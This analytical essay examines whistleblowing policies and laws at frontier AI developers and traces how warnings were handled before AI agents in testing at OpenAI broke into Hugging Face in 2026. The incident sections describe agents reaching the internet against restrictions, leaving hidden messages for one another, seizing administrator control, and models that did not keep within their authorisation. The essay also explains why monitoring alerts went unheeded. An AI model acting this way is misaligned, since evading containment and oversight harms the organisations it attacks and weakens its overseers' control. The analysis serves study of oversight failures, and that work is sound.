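| xAI | No policy | No, only breaches of law, according to the company | 1.0 |

xAI's answers date from the 2025 questionnaire, which the Future of Life Institute also published. The company said that its policy set no deadlines for answering reports and named no specific forms of retaliation that it prohibits. If those answers still hold, an xAI engineer who believes that a lawful product is dangerous has no recognised concern to report.

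### How much the scores mean

The institute scored each policy by rating 29 items from 0 to 10, in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigation, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It took most of the items from an international standard on whistleblowing, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company gets no points for an item if the institute has no information about it.

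The evidence includes the companies' own answers as well as published documents, which is how Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy. Nobody outside Google can check whether its answers match its internal rules. OpenAI's staff can at least hold their employer to its published policy.

Some individual ratings are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although the Integrity Line lets Compliance and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. Changing that rating to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI the full 10 points each for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although those promises apply to misconduct. An assessment of safety concerns alone would remove those 20 points. With both changes,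 OpenAI's score would be about 4.8.

AIWI reached a fairly favourable view of the same policy by a different method. It had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 version against the EU directive and the principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before receiving the recommendations, so the review may not have caused the changes.

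AIWI still found no right to appeal and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of the legal department and senior executives. It also found no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders, whereas the institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for a channel for reporting such leaders. Two specialist organisations disagreed about whether the same document contains an important safeguard, so differences of a few tenths of a point between companies mean little. The gap between xAI and the others, however, is too large for such disagreements to explain.

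The institute also had a panel of experts grade the companies' safety frameworks. The grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI, and some companies outside this comparison got an F. A weak framework also weakens a reporting channel, because an employee will find it hard to show that anyone crossed a vague threshold. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its framework, but the institute wants the company to replace the framework's qualitative thresholds with measurable ones.

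### What employees know and expect

A good reporting policy achieves little if staff don't know about it or expect to be harmed for using it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI developers, and concluded that a large share of them did not know about or understand their companies' reporting systems. In an anonymous survey quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, one respondent was "not well-informed" about the procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected that reporting would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on how to report.

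AIWI gives no sample size for either the interviews or the survey, so "a large share" can't support an estimate for the industry. People who answer questions from a whistleblower group may also distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The quotations fit other research on ordinary firms, where employees worried more about their reputations than about dismissal.

Companies could easily collect better evidence. The Future of Life Institute suggests that each company survey its staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. However, AIWI reports that no major AI company publishes measures of how well its reporting system works.

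Employees who do know the system may still have reason to avoid it. According to AIWI, about 75% of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting wrongdoing had first raised it inside their firms. About 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. If both figures described the same population, people who started inside the firm would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. But the first figure covers only award winners, so the real ratio could be quite different. Part of the difference may also arise because a firm can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

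In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect employees from retaliation unless they have reported to the SEC. A lawyer might therefore sensibly advise an employee to contact the SEC before telling her managers, even though they could fix the problem sooner.

### An auditor who reports to the board

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed that AGI labs set up an internal audit team, which continually checks whether a firm's risk management works. Such a team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett argued that it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

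The idea addresses the problems described in both accounts of lost warnings. An auditor can ask to see test results without waiting for a frightened employee to speak. She can also compare what engineers wrote with what the board received, to see what was lost through uncertainty absorption. But Schuett acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits, that the team would cost money and slow some work down, and that its value would depend on the people in it. An auditor who doesn't understand the tests would catch only procedural lapses, such as missing signatures.

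The public record doesn't show that any frontier AI developer has set up such a team for AI risk. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows its reporting policy, but AIWI had no details of who would do them or what they would measure. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks concerns, but its job is to handle reports rather than look for problems. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up ways to audit its safety framework.

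### Whom the law protects

The most specific American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or addressing critical safety risks, so a contractor, or a salesperson who sees an alarming test result, may have no protection. Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

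The law forbids a developer to retaliate against one of these employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the Act or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports to a superior or to a colleague with the authority to investigate.

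SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Developers must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must also tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, and tell staff about their rights every year. An Illinois law gives the same protection for reports to the authorities and has the same rule on anonymous channels.

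AIWI found that OpenAI's policy links to the California law but doesn't promise the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice that the law requires. OpenAI has to follow the law either way, but an employee who reads only the policy won't learn that she may be entitled to monthly updates on her case. The quarterly reports could also come too late for urgent decisions. If a researcher raises a concern three weeks before a launch, the directors may not hear about it until two months after the launch.

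European law protects more people but ties that protection to breaches of EU law. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which the EU also applies to breaches of its AI Act, can protect former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders as well as current staff. The AI Act requires developers to manage certain risks, which makes some dangerous practices breaches. An engineer in Europe who sees a developer neglect one of these duties can therefore report a violation, even though the same neglect may be legal in Texas. In late 2025 the EU also opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI.

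The United States has no federal law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending in early November. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

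Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken or replace the state protections. House members introduced it in July 2026 to set federal safety rules for the largest models. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the package's sponsors, federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The final text of the bill would then determine whether employees in California kept their monthly updates.

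### When the danger is legal

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher runs 200 trials on a new model three weeks before its release. In three of them, the model seems to recognise that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously. She suspects that it might be less safe in ordinary use than its test scores suggest, but nobody has broken a law, and she can't say who would be hurt or how.

Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help her. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that the law didn't protect them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. SB 53 narrows this gap by protecting reports of danger even if the company has broken no rules. But three odd trials may not amount to a "specific and substantial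 danger", and a lawyer couldn't promise her that they did.

OpenAI's policy would cover her if she worked there, since it requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. But AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it says so, and that American technology companies normally employ people at will, which means they can dismiss them without showing a good reason. A court might therefore not enforce the policy, and the law is narrower and might not apply to her. Both would protect her better if she waited for stronger evidence, although an early warning would give the firm more time to act.

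A firm can also dismiss an employee who has raised concerns and give another reason for it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and her co-authors argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell from these facts which side is right, and some colleagues will assume that the dismissal was retaliation.

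A law that protected every good-faith worry about AI could be misused. Transformer reports that executives fear staff would release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. An employee who expected a bad review might also file a vague concern to make dismissal harder. To reduce both problems, a law could protect early, uncertain concerns only when employees take them to a designated person in the firm or to a regulator, and require stronger grounds before protecting disclosures to the press. The EU directive already treats disclosure to the media more strictly than disclosure to an authority.

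### What a written policy leaves out

The Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because its analysts understand flying and have no power to punish pilots. OpenAI's policy provides for similar expertise by requiring Compliance to consult people who know the subject. It is less certain that the people who handle reports at any of these companies have no power to punish employees. They work for the firm whose launch a report might delay, and some of them may own shares in it.

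None of the published terms requires an answer before the launch date, which would matter most to the researcher with three odd trials. OpenAI's reviewers may send her concern to the board's safety committee, but she has no stated right to send it there herself, and the policy doesn't let her delay the release. As with Ines's call to the hotline, the researcher's report will affect the launch only if a reviewer takes it to the people in charge of the release.

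No policy can show how often reviewers do this. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes both its policies and their results, such as the number of reports, what happened to them, and how many reporters later left the firm. Anthropic has informally given some information about the use of its system in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Companies in other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

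Totals alone would be as ambiguous as the error counts from the hospital wards. Three dates for each safety concern about a coming release would be more informative: when the employee reported it, when someone with authority over the release decided what to do, and when the product shipped. A developer could publish these without naming anyone or revealing a trade secret. If decisions regularly came after the product shipped, outsiders would know that the channel was too slow.

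## Warnings taken up and warnings missed at AI developers in 2026

Outsiders can now reconstruct many of the dates in a series of warnings at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) In August OpenAI published an incident report showing that its staff had seen agents misbehave as early as May. Newspapers have since reported what employees told executives before the attack.

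### Two emails to executives

Some months before July, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in September 2026, in an article carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

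The executives may not have "ignored" the concern, since they gave the employees an answer and a reason. It had reached people who could change the tests, and they decided not to. But their reported answer was about the timetable, not whether the monitoring was good enough. This is closer to what happened at Thiokol, where managers overruled their engineers in half an hour, than at GM, where committees spent years discussing a defect as an inconvenience.

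The incentives part of the incentives-and-channels account explains the emails well, but these employees spoke up and didn't need a new channel to reach the top. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. However, OpenAI's written policy tells reviewers to check whether people with authority and enough knowledge have settled a matter. The executives had settled this one, so a reviewer might have closed the case unless she doubted that they knew enough about the monitoring.

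The published account doesn't show how specific the emails were. A general worry about monitoring would be a weaker warning than a prediction that agents would attack another company, and executives probably receive many general worries.

### What staff saw in May and June

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in OpenAI's internal service for downloading software. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. An internal team noticed both around that time, which is when Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, say the company learned of the problem.

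OpenAI's report doesn't identify anyone the team told or any decision that followed. The team may have warned a manager who did nothing, or may have treated the notes as an interesting research finding. The team noticed the problem but the company didn't take up the concern, and the public record doesn't show at what point it was dropped.

The next warning got further because staff took it up, but it still changed nothing. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service to leave messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

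OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's reasoning. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software, so the staff may have seen signs of hacking as a normal part of the test. The same signs during a spreadsheet exercise might have alarmed everyone. GM's engineers made a similar mistake when they had a category for engine stalls and stopped asking what else a stall might cause.

OpenAI gives a similar diagnosis, writing that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". An agent that leaves notes for other agents could be a matter for the security team, for researchers who study how models behave, or for whoever designed the test. Each group could reasonably think another should deal with it.

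The on-call staff may also have known that executives wanted the tests finished quickly. Stopping a run would have delayed researchers, and a false alarm would have been embarrassing. Nobody has published evidence about what the staff knew or feared, so either account could explain the June decision.

It is clearer that the test would continue unless somebody stopped it. If a rule had paused any test until somebody explained an alert, the same uncertainty would have kept the test paused. OpenAI has since moved towards such a rule.

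### An outage changes the response

The agents used the software service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

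Luhmann had noticed that technical breakdowns attract attention by themselves, as this one did. On 27 June the activity was a suspicious pattern that could wait. Eight days later the problem included a broken service that researchers needed for their work, so someone had to act. The evidence of a break-in was also stronger by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the outage.

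The repair left out something people in the company already knew. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. They may still have received a report that mentioned the message board where it was easy to miss, or one that left it out.

Either way, responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response didn't take it into account. Uncertainty absorption could produce this gap without anyone hiding anything. If the June responders had filed an accurate summary such as "activity from an ExploitGym run, no need to stop", a leader who read it would have learned nothing about agents working together.

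### Learning of the attack from the victim

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to unusual activity that they linked to ExploitGym, and they stopped the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

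Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about a week. Nobody could raise a concern about an attack they hadn't noticed, so stronger whistleblower protection would have made no difference between 11 and 13 July. It could have mattered in the weeks before, if anyone who saw the earlier signs was afraid to press their concerns.

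OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but adds that it has "the benefit of hindsight". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the same events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's point about hindsight is partly fair. A large research network presumably sets off many alerts, and without knowing how many were harmless, outsiders can't tell how much the 27 June alert should have stood out. But agents that reached the internet in May broke an existing restriction, and seeing that it had failed did not require knowing what happened in July.

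Outsiders later found signs that OpenAI had missed. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that catching this in May could have prevented the later attack. He and other researchers found no evidence that the May probing had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he found.

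The same report describes suspicious activity on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees did not realise the company's agents were responsible until after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found out.

### Years of warnings about spies

In November 2026 Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, which NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, relies largely on five people familiar with the company. They said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

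Most of these warnings were about outsiders gaining access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access to it could see technical details of projects they didn't work on. The company responded that it invests heavily in security and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China from stealing its secrets. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), OpenAI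 said that it had dealt with the hack before he joined and disagreed with his description of its security. The reports don't show whether the board acted on the memo.

In the Reuters report, three people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This complaint is closer to a prediction that OpenAI's own agents would attack somebody than the warnings about Chinese spies are, and it would be hindsight bias to count every one of those warnings as such a prediction.

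The missing reviews could support either account. A regular review is a decision premise because it sets a date when somebody has to answer questions about a sandbox. Without one, an engineer with doubts had to find a manager and persuade him to make time. But managers worried about falling behind Google also had little reason to schedule reviews that would slow research. Over several years, incentives can determine which rules a firm adopts, and the firm then misses warnings because of those rules, even when nobody is thinking about the competition.

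### A bug report and a friend at the company

Security researchers outside OpenAI had some of the same difficulties as employees. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

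In September another group, the Objective-See Foundation, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. It reported the flaw through OpenAI's official programme, which pays outsiders for such reports. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, told The New York Times that the report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who all responded. The company then fixed the flaw. Pusateri said that OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account.

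Wardle had no reason to fear retaliation, and OpenAI was offering him money to report. His concern still got stuck on its way to the right engineers until a personal contact intervened. A researcher without a friend at the company might have waited much longer. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's channels were still slow despite the public attention.

### What Anthropic didn't notice

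Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. DT Next adds that Anthropic, Google and Meta did not know their models were attacking outside systems.

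Up to four months passed between the first of these tests and Anthropic's announcement. It came nine days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's troubles may have prompted Anthropic to look again at old tests. On the public record, this case stops at the first stage, since no employee seems to have had a concern that anyone could suppress.

A reviewer who believes that a test is closed off from the outside world will probably count a successful break-in as a high score. The systems-theoretic account explains this easily, because the test's design had already determined how reviewers would interpret a break-in. The multitask model may also be relevant, since it is hard to reward someone for checking that a test really is closed off.

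A company whose staff notice nothing leaves no record of warnings it didn't act on. Readers may therefore be too harsh on OpenAI, which has such a record, when they compare it with Anthropic. The error counts from the hospital wards were hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's staff had at least seen agents break the rules in May, which gave the company a chance to stop them.

### Two releases that OpenAI changed

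OpenAI did act on some concerns. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Axios reported later that month that OpenAI was delaying the release. In September the company confirmed the rating and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

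The framework already defined a "Critical" level, so once the company couldn't rule out that level for Astra, someone had to decide what to do about the release. No engineer had to persuade an executive that Astra was worrying in general. This is similar to the rule that no battery could ship if a pack exceeded 60°C.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

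Here a concern passed through every stage up to a costly decision. It is less certain that a written rule was responsible, because none of these reports identifies a threshold that the model failed. Managers may instead have listened to their researchers and changed their minds. They had strong reasons to listen, since days earlier the company had admitted that another agent had got past its new safeguards, and it had paused training of its most advanced models.

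### Did release rules make the difference?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that OpenAI acted on results tied to the release of a model and set aside warnings that weren't. This follows from Luhmann's theory, because somebody has to approve a release, and a test result that bears on the release has a place in that decision, while an email about monitoring doesn't. The table compares seven warnings that OpenAI received from inside the company or from its own monitoring.

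| Warning in 2026 | Tied to a release decision? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails about monitoring, months before July | No | Executives answered and kept to the schedule. |
| Team sees internet access and notes, late May | No | Staff noticed. No decision is on record. |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | No | On-call staff decided not to stop the test. |
| Outage, 4–5 July | No | OpenAI took the service offline, then restarted tests. |
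| Monitoring alert, 19 July | No | Responders stopped the test. |
| Astra's hacking ability, August | Yes | OpenAI delayed the release and restricted access. |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests, September | Yes | OpenAI cancelled the release. |

OpenAI acted on both release-related warnings and on two of the other five. This is weak evidence that a link to a release made OpenAI more likely to act. If the link made no difference, there would still be a 29% chance that both release-related warnings were among the four it acted on (6 of the 21 possible pairs).

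Timing separates the cases better, since OpenAI failed to act on the first three warnings but acted on the last four. If the order made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three failures all came first. These seven warnings aren't a random sample, so neither number is a proper statistical test, but they show that timing is a strong alternative to the release hypothesis. By August the company knew what its agents could do, Hugging Face had become a victim, and state attorneys general were asking for documents.

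Executives now had much more to lose from another incident. This would have brought their interests closer to those of their safety researchers, which in the cheap-talk model makes warnings easier to believe. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore have resulted more from the events of July than from any rule.

The two July alerts also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since OpenAI acted on both without a release at stake. A broader version still fits the outage, which was like a release in that leaving things as they were had an immediate downside and somebody had to choose. The alert of 19 July fits less well, because responders could have let the test run, as their colleagues had in June. But they were working three days after Hugging Face announced a serious attack.

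A clearer test would need either a release-related result from before July, when nobody outside was watching, or an employee's general warning from after July. Wardle's bug report is the closest to the second. It was unrelated to a release and came when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, but it still stalled. This slightly favours the hypothesis, although an outsider's report of a software flaw may take a different route from an employee's email.

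Even if the hypothesis is right, release rules would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the danger arose while OpenAI was testing models, before any release meeting would have considered it. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. European law has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, which OpenAI hadn't done with this one.

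A release date can also make a firm less likely to act on a warning. OpenAI tests models partly to decide what safeguards they need before release, and the executives reportedly told the two employees that these tests had to go quickly to keep the releases on schedule. A rule that requires a test result before release gives people a reason to run the test, but it doesn't make them run it safely unless it also specifies what must happen when a test goes wrong.

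### Who is telling the story

The evidence for each account comes mostly from people with a reason to prefer it. Current and former employees, most of them anonymous, say executives put speed ahead of security. OpenAI's report says the behaviour was unfamiliar and didn't fit existing categories, and that its importance wasn't apparent to leaders. An employee may naturally blame the managers who rejected their warning, and a company facing subpoenas has good reason to blame its procedures rather than an executive's decision.

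The emails are stronger evidence than the interviews because employees wrote them before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack, so hindsight can't have influenced them. However, journalists chose which parts to publish, and the Times has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The claim that managers repeatedly dismissed concerns depends more on what employees remembered after the attack and on messages that only the newspaper has seen.

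This evidence has the same selection problem as the cockpit recordings. Reporters looked for warnings after a disaster, and nobody has published the concerns that OpenAI's executives accepted in the spring of 2026, or the ones they were right to reject.

An independent investigation could help explain some of this, but the one OpenAI arranged covers only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved in that period. Their 91-page analysis begins on the day the tests restarted, after the emails, the observations in May, the alert on 27 June and the outage. Outsiders have only OpenAI's report and its employees' accounts of what happened to those warnings inside the company. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. To find out why the June alert didn't stop the test, a reviewer would have to read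 what the on-call staff wrote that day and ask who else saw it.

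## When employees take concerns outside the firm

Outsiders know about the two emails to OpenAI's executives because The New York Times saw them. Whistleblowing means telling someone who can act, inside or outside the firm, about suspected wrongdoing or danger. An employee whose warning fails inside the firm can take it to a newspaper, a regulator or an independent researcher. She can also resign, with or without explaining why.

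### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman compared these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brand or an employee resigns, and voice means complaining in the hope of change. Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways kept giving bad service although they were losing business to lorries. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had been the first to switch. Railway managers no longer had to listen to them, and could rely on the state to cover the lost revenue.

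A firm can lose its critics in the same way. Suppose ten people in a department of 100 are willing to challenge a launch. Each year 30% of the remaining critics leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the firm replaces nobody. After three years about three critics remain among 69 people, so their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A manager surveying the department would find half the rate of dissent, although nobody had changed their mind and the products were no safer.

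In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit and gives voice time to work. The possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since managers listen more carefully to people they might lose. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The threat worked for the majority, but several of the company's best-known safety researchers apparently hadn't signed.

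Many of those researchers then left. Transformer counted eight departures by May 2024 among people known for their AI safety concerns, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. OpenAI also closed three teams that worked on long-term safety between May 2024 and February 2026, according to The Next Web. This looks like the drain Hirschman described, but OpenAI was also hiring, and some of the new safety researchers were just as outspoken.

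Hirschman also considered people who can't escape a problem by leaving. A customer who switches toaster brands can stop caring how the old one performs, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. He may stay in office to prevent something worse, and the worse things get, the more easily he can justify staying. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, because resigning doesn't make her any safer.

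### What happens to people who expose fraud

The best-known evidence on external whistleblowing concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), although detecting fraud was not the employees' job.

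In cases where the employee was named, 82% of whistleblowers said that as a result they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That figure relies on what whistleblowers alleged, and it leaves out those who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

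Most whistleblowers first raise their concerns inside the firm. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first complained to a superior or through an internal procedure. A broader survey by the Ethics Resource Center, published in 2012, found that 18% of American employees who reported misconduct ever reported it outside the firm, and only 2% did so without telling their employer.

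An outside disclosure is therefore usually a sign that managers have already had the warning. They may have been right to reject it, since people with mistaken concerns also go to regulators. In a 2013 study of 1,000 callers to a British whistleblowing advice line, 74% said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 60% had received no response from management. People who are satisfied with the response have little reason to call an advice line, so these figures exaggerate how often managers ignore reports.

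### Paying people to report

The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used it to study the effect of rewards on whistleblowing. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often use the Act, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, such as how many staff see the bills, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

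Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the rewards for reporting securities fraud that Congress introduced in 2010. They compared firms for which the new law made a large difference with firms whose employees could already expect rewards under state laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% more in the first group. This suggests that rewards can deter misconduct as well as reveal it, because managers have to worry that employees might earn money by reporting them.

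Rewards can also weaken a sense of duty. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 employees hypothetical cases of misconduct and found that a small payment could make people less willing to report something they considered morally outrageous. However, the drug-fraud whistleblowers received a median of $3 million, and all of them told Kesselheim's team that money hadn't motivated them. People may misjudge their own motives, but an employee who expects to lose her career might need the money even if it isn't her reason for reporting.

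New York's city council is considering a proposal by its speaker, Julie Menin, to give AI whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties that result from the violations they report, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This would suit an employee who found that her company had lied to a regulator, but it would offer nothing to the researcher with three odd trials described earlier, because there is no fine to share when a danger doesn't break the law.

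### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that staff leaving OpenAI had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. If a researcher left because she thought a product was dangerous, the public and her former colleagues might never learn why.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign. According to The New York Times, he risked about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. That sum was an unusually clear value of L in the inequality from the section on incentives, because OpenAI set the penalty and wrote it into a contract. As with Coxon's resignation, his willingness to lose so much money made his later warnings easier to believe.

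Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Employees had lived with the agreement for years, but less than a week after Piper's first article, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises. The change was also easy to make because it did not require OpenAI to delay a product.

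Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), an Associated Press report published in The Star, stressed the demand for stronger protection for whistleblowers.

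Five senators wrote to Altman that summer, after anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The senators asked about agreements that might stop employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog. They also noted in the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

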